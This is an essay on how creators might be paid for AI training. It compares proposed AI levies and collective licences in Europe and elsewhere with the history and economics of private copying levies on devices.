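Users receive a model's output where they are, even if the developer trained the model elsewhere. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, argued on 9 November that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, and that payment should be due even if nobody can recognise a particular work in it. Cornelißen explains that paying authors on this basis would spare them a difficult problem of proof. An author who sues today must show that her book was in the training data, which she can usually do only if the model reproduces recognisable parts of it.

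Hubig's argument has a gap, because the server that generates the picture may also be in Virginia. The law would have to treat output as generated where the user receives it. Drexl's proposal does roughly this by charging companies for making AI output possible within the country. Open Future's proposal avoids the question by charging for the commercial supply of model access on the EU market. A levy on sales would apply to an American developer in the same way that EU safety rules apply to a toy maker that sells in the EU, wherever its factory is.

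But a levy on sales misses open models, whose developers publish their parameters. A European company can download one and run it on its own computers without buying access. Open Future would exempt research and open-source releases until somebody supplies the model commercially, but it has not settled exactly where to draw the line. Drexl would charge commercial operators of AI systems as well as providers, so his levy could apply to a company that runs a free model for profit.

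### Revenue, usage or computing power

Most of the recent proposals would charge AI providers a percentage of revenue. According to Bot Populi, a December 2025 working paper from India's government proposed such a levy, which would pay registered rightsholders through collecting societies. Unlike Raghavan and Schneier's fee, a revenue levy doesn't require counting words or pictures.

A levy on revenue requires a decision about which revenue counts. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on copyright and AI, suggested an interim fee of 5 to 7% of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objected that he had not said whose revenue, or from what activity. The answer would determine whether the fee applied to Google's search advertising.

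A narrower base is fairer but easier to avoid. Suppose a company sells office software for €17 a month, or €20 with an AI assistant. If only the extra €3 counts as AI revenue, a levy of 1.5% raises 4.5 cents per customer each month. If the whole subscription counts, it raises 30 cents. A company that adds the assistant at no extra charge could claim to have no AI revenue. Open Future lists as an unsettled question how to measure use in cases of "deemed model access", which would presumably cover companies that supply a model without charging separately for it.

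A levy based on usage would cover free assistants, but it requires a rule for which uses count. Under Senftleben's proposal, a provider owes money for any output that would be original enough for copyright if a person had made it. A poem would qualify, a sorted list of invoices would not, and a polite email might or might not. Nobody can examine billions of outputs individually, so a collecting society would have to take samples or assume that a fixed share qualifies. The levy would then work much like a charge on total volume or revenue.

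None of the four proposals uses computing power as its base. Regulators could measure it fairly easily, but a levy on training compute would have the same territorial problem as any other training levy. A developer that learned to train with half as many chips would also halve its levy while using the same books. Koboldt's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes a levy based on a model's capability. Like Vincent's commons-rent tax, this would need a measure of capability that both companies and governments accept.

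Who sets the rate affects how easily it can change. If parliament writes a percentage into law, companies can plan for it, but creators who want a higher rate have to persuade parliament to amend the law. The preferred option in a study for the European Parliament (2025) is a regulator that would set the royalty under a statutory licence and balance the interests of creators, developers and users. The study predicts that users would bear most of the cost, so they too have an interest in the rate. Senftleben leaves the amount to tariffs, with "equitable remuneration" as the legal standard.

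### Senftleben's charge on output

Senftleben models his levy on the single equitable payment that radio stations owe under EU law when they play commercial recordings. He would have AI providers, and possibly some users, pay in a similar way for literary and artistic output. He would make collective management mandatory, so that only a collecting society could claim the money.

Under the levy, a novelist could still sue if a chatbot reproduced a recognisable part of their novel. The levy is meant for output that uses only ideas, styles and general techniques, which copyright does not protect. Senftleben therefore has to explain why an AI company should pay for what a human writer may use for free, and he offers three possible legal grounds.

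One is the *domaine public payant*, or paying public domain, under which living artists collectively charge for the use of works and forms that nobody owns. He argues that artists preserve and develop these works and forms, so they may ask for payment when a machine exploits them. The argument resembles the case for treating AI as a common inheritance, except that it entitles only artists to payment.

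Another argument for a levy is that every prompt uses parameters that represent, in abstract form, what the model learned from human works. A legislature could give authors a right to payment for that use but no power to forbid it. This argument may justify too broad a levy, because a request to fix a line of code also uses parameters learned from human writing. It would be hard to explain why only poems and pictures should incur the charge.

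Senftleben's third ground seems the most secure, because it builds on the existing rule that copyright exceptions must not unreasonably prejudice authors. He argues that large volumes of AI output can do so even when they copy no protected expression, and that fair payment can reduce the harm to a level the law permits. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned this way in a 1999 case about a service that copied and sent out documents. Senftleben thinks judges could develop the payment right themselves if legislators do not act.

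A legislature that wanted to raise as much money as possible could require both training licences and the output levy. Senftleben expects most legislatures to look for a balance, in which case the levy could replace the licences. Developers would then be free to train on everything and would pay the levy on the output of the systems they sell.

### Drexl's payment for competition

Drexl starts from AI's effect on the market for creative work. Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* explains his distinction between imitation, where somebody copies a work, and substitution, where something new serves the same purpose. Copyright restrains imitation but deliberately permits substitution, because readers benefit when writers compete to produce different books. An AI article can draw readers away from a newspaper without copying any of its sentences.

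In November 2025 GEMA, a German music collecting society, won a case against OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that a model had memorised. Drexl considers this a limited victory. Developers try to prevent memorisation, and a model that produces only new lyrics can still put songwriters out of work.

He compared four legal options in 2025. Extended collective licences would pay rights holders, who may not be the authors, and might not cover training done abroad. An exception for training that requires payment could favour authors but would have the same territorial problem. Requiring payment when the AI system is distributed instead would solve that problem, but the payment would no longer match the freedom to train that it was meant to compensate for. He therefore prefers a separate right to a share of AI turnover, which would not require proof that anyone used a particular author's work.

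In 2026 he called this a right to fair compensation. Authors would hold the right and could not transfer it, and publishers would get no share. Collecting societies would pay the compensation as a surcharge on what they already distribute over a five-year period. With a surcharge of 10%, a novelist who received €800 in ordinary payments would get another €80. No one would have to trace her influence on a model, and she would be paid even if no developer had ever used her books.

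The method is cheap to run, but it rewards past success. The forum user receives nothing from a collecting society, so a 10% surcharge would pay them nothing. If AI drove a writer out of the market, her surcharge would shrink along with her ordinary royalties, even though Drexl's argument is about people like her. The five-year period would only delay the decline.

In *EU Copyright Reform*, Drexl (2026) argues that reform should protect authors' livelihoods while preserving incentives to develop AI. But his reasoning makes it harder to explain why only authors should receive the money, since dispatchers and call-centre workers face substitution too. He answers that AI developers need a continuing supply of human work to train on, and that democracy needs journalists and artists. Someone who lost an office job might accept that journalism has a special role in a democracy, but she could reasonably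 ask why that entitles a writer of advertising jingles to compensation and not her.

For journalism, Drexl suggests an additional levy on households, like the one that funds public broadcasting in Germany. Voters would decide each year which press publishers received the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of its costs on paying journalists. This is the only one of these ideas that gives ordinary people a regular say in where the money goes, but they would also pay the levy.

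### What Mistral's levy would pay

Mensch proposed a levy on every commercial provider that places AI models on the European market, including American and Chinese providers. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, he said that the opt-out for rightsholders had "proven unworkable in practice" and that legal uncertainty was holding back investment. The levy would go to a central European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. In return, developers would be shielded from liability for training on material accessible online, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. They could still sign licences for uses other than training.

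European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* puts the reported rate at about 1 to 1.5% of revenue. Electron Libre reported 3 to 5%, and Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) cited a range of 1 to 5% that Mistral had not confirmed.

If providers sold €20 billion of AI services in Europe each year, a levy of 1 to 1.5% would raise €200 million to €300 million. Shared equally among 8 million cultural workers, this would give each of them €25 to €37.50, before the cost of finding and paying them. Even the highest reported rate, 5%, would give each worker only €125. Paying each worker €500 a year would require a levy of 20%, or annual sales of about €267 billion at a rate of 1.5%.

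A fund could do more with the same money by giving it to fewer people. It could award 10,000 grants of €20,000 to €30,000, each enough to finish a book or a film script, but only one worker in 800 would get one. It could instead pay €5,000 to each of 40,000 to 60,000 creators who had lost work to AI. That would be closer to the social and cultural funds Senftleben proposed in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) to improve authors' living and working conditions.

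At these rates a fund is the better use of the money, but it compensates creators poorly. A grant could go to a beginner who has published nothing rather than to a novelist whose books are in the training data. If a government announced the levy as payment for creators' work, it would disappoint most of those creators. Presenting it as support for culture would be more honest, but it would not resolve the complaint of creators who think companies took their work.

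Open Future would split its fund between rightsholders and institutions such as libraries, but it does not specify the shares. If 70% of a €300 million fund went to collecting societies, and authors and performers were guaranteed half of that, they would receive €105 million, or about €13 each for 8 million people.

Open Future's plan also gives publishers a reason to move work from the open web behind paywalls, where they could keep selling training licences for it. A newspaper that expected little from the fund might put up a paywall, and readers who could not afford a subscription would lose access. Publishers could still negotiate over chatbots that fetch articles live, because the plan does not change the rules for that use.

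### The loss of the right to refuse

A writer may object to AI training at any price, perhaps because she does not want to help build something that could replace her. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) took this objection seriously in *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, written for the French culture ministry's copyright council. They considered compulsory schemes but recommended individual licences, with voluntary collective management for rightsholders who want it. They argued that EU law replaces the right to refuse with a right to payment only in exceptional situations, and that AI training is not one of them. They also thought it essential to preserve consent because rightsholders already feel dispossessed. In March 2026, the European Parliament likewise rejected a global licence that would allow training in return for a flat payment.

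Defenders of levies reply that the right to refuse brings in little money. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* gives the example of GPT-NL, a Dutch model whose developers made an agreement with news publishers. The publishers receive nothing upfront but get 50% of the model's licence revenue, which could be very little if the model cannot compete. If it earned €2 million a year, they would share €1 million, whereas a 1.5% levy on €20 billion of sales would raise €300 million. Under a levy, creators would lose the power to refuse individual developers but gain a claim on the revenue of all of them. This is a good argument about money, but it does not address the objection of writers who would refuse at any price.

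Senftleben proposes a compromise, which he calls a basic AI remuneration. Every author who belongs to a collecting society would receive it by default, but could give it up to sign a better licence of their own or to withdraw their work from training. Germany's proposal seems to work the same way, since Mills describes collective royalties for rightsholders who permit training and individual negotiation for those who opt out.

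The compromise works less well for models trained abroad. The levy can reach an American developer through its sales in Europe, but a European author's refusal may not bind that developer when it trains a model in Virginia. An author who withdrew on principle could lose her payment and still have her book used for training. To make her refusal count, the EU would have to require foreign developers to respect it as a condition of selling in Europe, and check that they had.

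### Money that stops at the publisher

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in October 2026 that politicians can defend payments for AI training "in the name of creators' human rights" while creators get little or nothing. Rijo (2026) summarises her paper in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Because the rightsholder is often a company, stronger copyright may enrich the company rather than the creator. The human right that supporters cite protects authors' interests in works they produced themselves. Izyumenko examined both a general AI levy for culture and a separate payment right for each creator, and found a weakness in each.

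Contracts can keep AI income from reaching authors. Under a buy-out contract, an author takes a single fee for all future uses, so she has little basis for claiming a share of it. Senftleben adds that a publisher could call its deal with a developer a "data supply contract" and argue that the author's right to a share of licence fees does not apply. Authors can sometimes invoke laws that guarantee fair pay whatever the contract says, but many don't because they fear that producers will blacklist them as difficult.

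A payment right that authors cannot sign away, claimed for them by a collecting society, deals with much of this, because no author has to confront her publisher and publishers have no individual claimants to blacklist. Drexl's levy goes furthest, since it gives publishers nothing, while Open Future's proposal only guarantees authors and performers a portion. Senftleben's basic remuneration would also give authors a benchmark, so an author could tell if her publisher had signed an AI licence that paid her less than the default.

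Publishers could respond by offering lower advances, which could easily cancel out a small payment. An author who expected €30 a year from the levy might not notice that her next advance was €100 lower. Excluding publishers would also make the levy harder to pass, because they are better organised than authors and would object.

### A levy that a developer wants

Mistral would benefit from its own proposal, which is the most obvious reason to distrust it. A company that trains in Europe has to respect opt-outs and risks lawsuits if it gets them wrong, while American competitors can train at home under different rules. The levy would charge all of them the same percentage, but Mistral would gain a legal freedom that its competitors may already have. At the reported rate, a developer with €1 billion in European sales would pay €10 million to €15 million a year for that freedom.

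A levy can benefit its proposer and still be a good idea. A bargain usually benefits whoever proposes it, and creators also gain if they currently receive nothing. Mensch presented the levy as a starting point for discussion. Sacem, the main French society for songwriters and composers, welcomed it cautiously, according to Electron Libre, while producers preferred voluntary licences. Not all of the industry wants a levy. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected to a payment duty on web-scale training and to any national layer of rules on top of EU law. Part of its case relies on EU law already permitting text and data mining, which is a weaker argument against a charge on output or sales.

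Creators have better reason to object to the terms. A shield from liability is worth most to companies that have already trained on disputed material, and the Parliament has asked for payment for past use as well. If the levy covered only future sales but the shield also covered past training, developers would get years of training for free. Legislators could limit the shield to training after the levy begins, or require a separate payment for past use. They could also make the shield expire after five years, so that developers would have to renegotiate the rate once everyone knew how much AI companies were earning in Europe.

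## What private copying levies achieved

Europe has made companies pay private copying levies for sixty years. These are charges on blank media and devices, from cassettes to phones, that compensate rightsholders for the copies people make at home. Most designs for an AI levy borrow something from this system. *A statutory compensation model for AI training* (Madera, 2025) proposes adopting its whole structure, with AI developers paying the levy as device makers do now.

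### The licence that hardly anyone bought

The levy grew out of a failed attempt to license home taping, which Bernt Hugenholtz describes in a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012). In 1950, as the first tape recorders reached German shops, the collecting society GEMA proposed that every owner pay for permission to record music at home. It charged 10 marks per machine per year, and later 12. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million recorders, but only about 5,000 owners had taken out a licence.

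The courts agreed with GEMA that owners needed permission. German law had allowed copying for personal use since 1901, but in 1955 the Federal Court of Justice held that this exception was meant mainly for musicians who copied sheet music by hand. To enforce its right, GEMA asked the courts to make manufacturers collect buyers' names through their dealers, so that it could check on the buyers or offer them a licence. One commentator said the plan recalled a police state. In 1964 the court refused, because the German constitution protects the privacy of the home. The judges suggested that manufacturers could make a single payment for each machine instead.

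Parliament adopted the idea in 1965. People could tape at home without asking permission, and manufacturers and importers owed a collecting society up to 5% of the factory price of each recorder. An earlier government draft would have charged recorder owners, but a parliamentary committee doubted that anyone could enforce such claims. The committee expected manufacturers to add the levy to their prices, so the public, which had declined to buy GEMA's licence, would now pay for home taping when buying a recorder.

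The levy raised about 4 million marks in its first year and six times as much by 1978. Austria adopted one about fifteen years after Germany, and most of western Europe had followed by the end of the 1990s. *Private Copying Global Study 2026*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, lists 31 European countries, up from 27 in 2017, and 13 African ones, up from four. The levy fared worse in some common-law countries. The British government endorsed one in 1986 but dropped it under pressure from tape makers and consumer groups. In 1993, Australia's High Court struck down the country's levy as an unconstitutional tax.

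### One phone, from tariff to songwriter

Levies on similar phones vary widely between European countries. DIGITALEUROPE's *The 60-Year Copyright Levies Saga* (2024) reports that the levy on a 128 GB phone was €3.25 in Spain, €15.50 in Portugal and up to €14 in France. DIGITALEUROPE represents the technology industry and wants to replace device levies, so its arguments deserve more suspicion than the levy figures it reports.

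Countries set the rate in different ways. In the Netherlands a special foundation decides it, as Dialogic's *Herijking tarieven thuiskopie* explains. In Germany manufacturers negotiate with ZPÜ, an agency that claims the money on behalf of nine collecting societies, according to ZPÜ's *General Questions*. Collecting societies first asked for more than €35 per phone in Germany and more than €70 in Sweden, and later settled for less.

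The manufacturer or importer then reports its sales, pays the levy and recovers what it can by raising its prices. DIGITALEUROPE says that a company selling several kinds of device in Greece may receive 72 invoices a quarter from 18 collecting societies.

When a hospital buys the phone for a nurse to use on her ward, the hospital should not bear the levy under EU law, because only private individuals can make private copies. If the price already includes the levy, the hospital can ask for a refund, but few organisations get one. DIGITALEUROPE puts the 2020 refund rate for professional use at 18% in Spain, 4% in Italy and 2.8% in Belgium. For France it gives 0.7%, in one place as a share of the refunds due and in another as a share of all levies collected. Either reading implies very few refunds, since 0.7% of all levies would be only 3.5% of what businesses were owed if they had paid a fifth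 of the total.

Private buyers get no refund of the levy. Before costs, €3.50 of a €14 levy in France goes to cultural projects and €10.50 goes to rightsholders in music, film, text and images. Authors receive half of the music portion, and performers and producers share the other half. Nobody records what each buyer copies, so collecting societies rely on surveys of copying habits. This means they don't have to trace individual uses, the task that makes contribution-based data dividends so difficult.

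Individual songwriters receive little money from the levies. *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011) reproduces the 2009 accounts of six Belgian music authors, which an artists' lobby group had gathered. Their levy income ranged from €27 to €582 and never exceeded 0.65% of their royalties. The €582 went to an author who had sold 650,000 albums. Six accounts from a lobby group prove little about Europe as a whole, but it is hard to dispute Kretschmer's conclusion that such sums are unlikely to affect anyone's decision to write music.

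Part of the levy goes to cultural funds. In 2009 Denmark reserved a third of levy revenue for social and cultural purposes, France a quarter, and Spain and Portugal a fifth. The French share came to just under €50 million in 2010, and a French lobby group credited the levy with supporting nearly 5,000 events. According to CISAC, more than 20 countries now have laws that direct some levy revenue to such purposes, including artists' pensions and training.

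The two sides also disagree about what households pay. CISAC estimates the cost at €1.14 to €3.19 per person per year. DIGITALEUROPE adds up the levies on the devices a family of four might own, including four phones, two tablets, two computers and a printer. Its totals are easier to compare with CISAC's annual estimate when spread over an assumed device lifetime of four years.

| Country | Levies on the family's devices | Per person per year |
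|---|---|---|
| Germany | €147.60 | €9.23 |
| France | €131.60 | €8.23 |
| Spain | €45.36 | €2.84 |
| Netherlands | €32.80 | €2.05 |
| Finland | €0 | €0 |

CISAC's median figures fit Spain and the Netherlands but understate the cost to a German or French family with many devices. Even for such a family, the levy costs less than many streaming services charge for one month.

### Revenue after the end of home taping

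Levy revenue in the EU rose from €173 million in 2001 to €568 million in 2004, after a directive required countries that permit private copying to ensure fair compensation. By 2009 it had fallen to €415 million, because blank tapes and discs were disappearing from shops and manufacturers were contesting levies on newer products. *Europe is a leader (and an exception) in the global collection* (Legrand, 2020) reported that worldwide revenue exceeded €1 billion in 2018. *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (CISAC, 2026) put it at €1.06 billion in 2024, the vast majority of it in Europe. The EU and worldwide figures cover different countries, so they do not form one series. Revenue in CISAC's series has been roughly flat since 2017, so inflation has reduced its value to about the level of 2007–2010.

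Copying has declined much faster. In Finland, the number of privately copied files fell by about two thirds between 2012 and 2023, according to survey figures that DIGITALEUROPE reproduces. Most people now stream their music and films, and streaming services pay for licences. In 2024, private copying supplied only 3% of the royalties that authors' societies collected worldwide, while digital services supplied 37%, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025).

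Revenue held up because the levy depends on device sales, not on how people use the devices. This provides a steady income but makes the charge harder to justify. Dutch collecting societies tried to justify it by counting the songs and films that subscribers save for offline use in services such as Spotify and Netflix as private copies. In April 2026 the EU's highest court held that they are not, because the service makes and encrypts the copies and controls access to them. Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying* points out that the same reasoning could apply to recordings on television set-top boxes, which still carry levies in some countries.

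Cloud storage has also disappointed rightsholders. The EU court accepts that a file in the cloud can be a private copy, but lets each country decide who pays. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that cloud providers do not owe the levy because German law attaches it to physical devices and media, according to heise online's *Cloud services do not have to pay copyright levy*. The Netherlands instead adds a surcharge for cloud copying to its levy on phones, tablets and computers.

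### Do buyers really pay?

The German parliament assumed in 1965 that manufacturers would pass the levy on. Kretschmer tested that assumption in a study for Britain's Intellectual Property Office. In April 2011 he collected the lowest available prices in 20 countries, some with levies and some without, for HP printers, Apple's iPod Touch and three tablet computers. He compared the prices with each country's levy and VAT.

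Sellers seem to have absorbed the levy on printers. An HP Officejet 4500 cost €68 both in Germany, where the levy was €12, and in Britain, which had no levy. After VAT and any levy, the manufacturer and retailer were left with €47 in Germany and €57 in Britain.

For the iPod Touch, Kretschmer concluded that Apple could pass on the full cost. The correlation between the price of the 64 GB model and the combined levy and VAT was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the printer it was 0.29. The iPod result is weaker evidence than it looks, because VAT is a percentage of the price, so a more expensive iPod carries more VAT even if tax isn't the reason it is more expensive.

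The prices fit his conclusion only loosely. Sweden was expensive generally. In the seven other EU countries with a levy, the 64 GB model cost an average of €347, compared with €340 in the five without one. The difference matches the average levy of about €7. But prices in the countries without a levy ranged from €299 to €391, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

Kretschmer called the system "deeply irrational". Latvia charged €1.42 on that iPod and Sweden €19.40, and annual levy revenue per person ranged from 2 cents in Romania to €2.60 in France. He found that no consistent idea of the harm from copying could explain these differences. His printer result also matters for a levy on AI providers, because a company with strong competitors may have to absorb the charge, while one with loyal customers can add it to the subscription price.

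### Disputes over who should pay

Padawan, a Spanish shop that sold blank discs and music players, refused to pay the levy, and its case reached the EU court in 2010. The court held that compensation must reflect the harm that private copying does to authors, and that a levy must be linked to the presumed use of the device for such copying (Poort, 2013, *Copyright levies*). Spain therefore could not charge the levy on devices that companies bought for their own work. Private buyers had to pay even if they copied nothing and only stored their own photographs, because the court presumed that they would use all of a device's functions, including copying.

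In 2013, the court ruled on Amazon's challenge to Austria's levy. It allowed countries to charge everyone first and refund businesses later, but only if exempting businesses in advance was impractical and the refunds worked. It also let Austria give half of the money to social and cultural institutions, provided that the institutions benefited the people entitled to compensation and did not discriminate among them.

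In Spain, a campaign called *Todos contra el canon* ("Everyone against the levy") gathered more than a million signatures, and a new government abolished the levy at the end of 2011. It instead paid rightsholders about €5 million a year from the state budget, or 11 cents per resident, compared with €1.70 in levy revenue in 2009. EGEDA, a society for film and television producers, challenged this scheme in court with other collecting societies. In 2016 EU judges rejected it because all taxpayers funded it, including companies, which cannot make private copies. Spain brought the levy back in 2017.

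Finland still pays private copying compensation from its state budget, and in 2024 its government halved the amount to €5.5 million a year, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report*. Funding compensation from general taxation spares device buyers a levy, but a finance minister can cut it whenever the budget is tight.

In October 2014 Britain made it legal for people to copy, for their own use, music they had bought, without compensating copyright holders. The government argued, partly from Kretschmer's research, that sellers had already included the value of such copying in their prices. Musicians' and music industry groups challenged the exception, and in 2015 the High Court quashed it because the government's evidence did not justify the absence of compensation. No British government has since introduced a levy to restore the exception.

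Canada had a levy on blank media, and in 2003 its Copyright Board extended it to music players, at up to C$25 each. The Federal Court of Appeal struck down the extension in 2004 because the law covered only blank media, not devices with built-in memory. When opposition politicians tried to change the law in 2010, Conservative ministers attacked the plan as an "iPod tax". The levy still covers only blank audio media, which few people buy.

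France's dispute concerned refurbished phones, for which the first owner may already have paid a levy. Charging again makes second-hand phones less attractive, which conflicts with the government's aim of getting people to throw away fewer devices. The country's highest administrative court annulled the rates in December 2022 (Creative Industries News, *France's highest administrative court annuls the agreement on private copying rates*). By late 2024, however, DIGITALEUROPE was again listing France among the countries that charged for refurbished goods.

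### Did the levy give the public a reason to accept anything?

There is little good evidence on whether buyers know about the levy or think it fair. DIGITALEUROPE writes that most consumers are unaware of it, but cites no survey. Kretschmer described levy systems as "little understood", and found in 2011 that only Belgium required sellers to add the levy explicitly to the retail price. People cannot approve of a payment they have never heard of, so compensation probably could not lead to consent for most buyers.

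Making the levy visible might not have helped. In Spain and Canada, opponents did much to publicise it, and they called it a tax. These examples overrepresent hostility, since a buyer who thinks €3 for musicians is reasonable has no reason to sign a petition. But they suggest that supporters should explain a levy before its opponents do. Kretschmer proposed printing the levy on receipts, with a clear statement of what the buyer could copy in return.

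The levy lasted because organised groups depended on it. Kretschmer found collecting societies strongly in favour, artists' representatives in favour, and technology companies and consumer organisations against. In 2006 the European Commission prepared a recommendation that might have led to phasing levies out, but French opposition reportedly blocked it, partly out of concern for the collecting societies' income and the cultural subsidies. In 2011 a Dutch minister announced the end of the levy, yet the Netherlands now charges it on phones and computers. Paraguay halved the levy on some imported devices in 2024 and restored it the following year after objections. This is policy feedback, but the groups that defended the levy receive the money, and the consumer organisations that represent the people who pay it were opposed.

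In return for the levy, buyers could copy at home without a licence, and no collecting society could demand their names. This protected their privacy but earned little gratitude, since most people thought they were entitled to copy their own records anyway. Many governments were also reluctant to admit that the levy bought any permission. The legal scholar Séverine Dusollier told Courthouse News that the April 2026 ruling rejects the idea that private copying could be a right of the user.

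An AI levy would offer the public less than private copying levies did. People who bought tape recorders paid the levy and received permission to tape. Under most AI proposals, the developer would receive permission to train, while its customers might pay through higher prices and gain no new freedom.

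## Collective licences for AI training

Hardly anyone bought GEMA's home-taping licence, and the German parliament replaced it with a levy. GEMA now offers a licence for generative AI, as do collecting societies in Sweden, Britain and Denmark. Unlike a levy, which a company pays because the law requires it, a collective licence gives the company permission to use a particular set of works, so somebody has to be entitled to grant it.

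### Three ways to give permission

A voluntary licence covers the novelist's books only if she authorises a collecting society to license them for AI training. The society pools them with other members' works, negotiates a fee for the whole pool and shares out the money.

An extended collective licence also starts with rightsholders joining a society. It covers non-members only once a substantial number of rightsholders in their category have joined, as Gervais and Finlay (2026) explain in *Collective Management*. The licence then covers even a novelist who has never heard of the society, unless she opts out.

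Under a statutory licence, parliament itself gives the permission. A regulator or tribunal sets the rate, developers pay it, and a collecting society usually distributes the money. A novelist can ask her society to argue for a higher rate, but she cannot withdraw her books. American law already has such licences for some uses of music and for cable and satellite companies that retransmit broadcasts, as Samuelson (2025) noted in the conference keynote *Generative AI*.

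| Licence | If the novelist does nothing | If she objects | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Her books stay out, and she gets no fee | She need not act | The society and the developer |
| Extended | Her books are in, and she can claim a share | She must opt out | The society and the developer |
| Statutory | Her books are in, and she can claim a share | She cannot keep them out | A regulator or tribunal |

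Refusing a licence has an effect only where developers need one, and they would not need one in the United States if courts treated training as fair use.

### What societies are selling

GEMA presented its AI licence in September 2024. Under the licence, a generative music service would pay 30% of its net income, plus a further share when people later use the generated music. STIM, the Swedish society, launched its licence a year later and requires developers to use software that traces generated songs back to the music they draw on. The first company to take the STIM licence was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up.

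GEMA's rate is at least twenty times the 1 to 1.5% reported for Mistral's levy. A music service with €10 million in net income would owe GEMA €3 million, while a 1.5% levy on the same sum would raise €150,000. But the levy would be compulsory, whereas the service will pay GEMA only if it expects to lose in court or wants to avoid the risk.

In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has launched a Generative AI Training Licence with two partner bodies, one for publishers and one for authors. According to Gervais and Finlay, it covers the use of published text in training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and chatbots that fetch documents as they answer. The CLA designed it particularly for rightsholders who cannot negotiate their own deals.

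Several other "AI licences" mainly cover how businesses use AI models, rather than how developers build them. The US Copyright Clearance Center has added AI rights to the annual licences it sells to businesses, so that employees can, for example, have a model summarise journal articles. Australia's Copyright Agency lets its business customers put news articles into prompts and share the results with colleagues. These licences are easier to sell because the customers already pay for permission to copy and may need only an extra clause. But the fees come from the company that uses the chatbot, and they do not cover the developer's original training.

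### Denmark's double opt-out

On 8 December 2025 Denmark's culture ministry approved the country's first extended collective licence for AI (Foged 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). The licence belongs to Tekst & Node, a society for written works. It covers only AI tools for internal use, for example by companies, in primary school teaching and in the administration of educational institutions, so a developer could not use it to train a chatbot for the general public.

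If a Danish novelist does nothing, the EU's exception for text and data mining lets anyone with lawful access to her book mine it for free. If she reserves her rights, the exception no longer applies to her book, but the extended collective licence can cover it. The collecting society's customers then pay to use the book under the licence, and she is entitled to a share. To keep her book out altogether, she has to reserve her rights and also opt out of the licence.

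So a writer who wants to be paid for mining must first reserve the right to refuse it. Many Danish rightsholders have done so. The music society Koda and the Danish publishers' association advised their members to reserve their rights, and the national broadcaster and a large newspaper group reserved theirs. A self-published writer who received no such advice is more likely not to have reserved their rights, and therefore to receive no payment.

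Other EU countries would face the same problem. Wolters Kluwer points out that a national licence cannot override an exception that comes from EU law, so it can operate only where a rightsholder has validly opted out. A national licence also applies only within its own country, so a developer that wanted to train on European books might need a separate licence in every country that offered one. An EU-wide licence would need new EU legislation.

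### Spain's two-month decree

In November 2024, Spain's government published a draft decree to create an extended collective licence for generative AI, the first in the EU. It withdrew the draft two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations.

The draft let rightsholders opt out and gave developers ten working days to "cease using" their works. It did not explain how a developer could do this with a model already on the market. A model does not store each work as a separate file that the developer can delete, and retraining without the work could cost far more than the licence. A Spanish novelist who heard about the licence only after training had finished could, at best, have kept her novel out of the next model by opting out.

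Wolters Kluwer lists other questions that any such licence has to settle. A licence that covers only copying during training leaves the developer open to a lawsuit when its chatbot reproduces a passage word for word. Extending the licence to those outputs would take much more control away from authors who never joined the society. A developer that already has a direct deal with a publisher might also pay twice for the same books.

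Despite these problems, an EU Council survey found that collecting societies preferred extended licences. Such licences benefit a society by letting it sell licences for works whose owners never joined it. The authors' organisations in Spain, by contrast, were defending authors' right to be asked. A government that consults only the societies could easily mistake their support for creators' support.

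### Licences that nobody can refuse

India has proposed the broadest statutory licence. The December 2025 working paper that suggested a levy on AI revenue combined it with a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Creators would have a right to payment but could not withhold their work. The forum user would give up little, because she already has no practical power to refuse, but a well-known novelist could no longer hold out for a better price.

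Australia has not chosen a form of licensing. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended that the government urgently consult the creative industries about a way to pay creators for commercial AI output based on their work. In October 2025 the government ruled out an exception for text and data mining, and asked its advisory group on copyright and AI to consider whether to set up a paid collective licensing framework or leave licensing to the market. Because Australian developers have no such exception, a collective licence there would not need Denmark's double opt-out.

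Gervais and Finlay regard compulsory licences as a fallback for cases where voluntary ones cannot work. Whether AI training is such a case depends largely on how much of the training data a voluntary licence could cover.

### What the European Parliament asked for

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament backed voluntary collective licences by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Its resolution, officially summarised in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), asks the Commission to help set up these licences sector by sector, open to individual creators and small companies. Developers would have to respect a refusal, and the EU's Intellectual Property Office would keep a list of refusals in a few standard machine-readable formats.

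The resolution would also strengthen rightsholders' bargaining position through a rebuttable presumption. If a developer did not meet its duty to disclose what it had used, a court would assume that it had used the novelist's book unless it proved otherwise. If the developer lost, it would pay her reasonable legal costs. At present she has to prove that her book was in a dataset she cannot see. The presumption might make a licence cheaper for a developer than disclosure or a lawsuit.

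The European Parliament wants the Commission to look for a way to pay rightsholders for past training, but it opposes a global licence for a flat-rate payment. The legal affairs committee's version, the *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), bases this opposition on the view that the price should be proportionate and that rightsholders and developers should negotiate it in good faith.

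That is hard to do for training that has already happened. A novelist's bargaining power comes mainly from her ability to refuse, and it is too late to refuse once the model exists. Unless the threat of a lawsuit makes the developer negotiate, someone will have to set the amount, and the result could look much like the flat payment that Parliament rejected. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examined policy documents from several jurisdictions and found no generally applicable, binding way for rightsholders to get redress for training that predates new rules.

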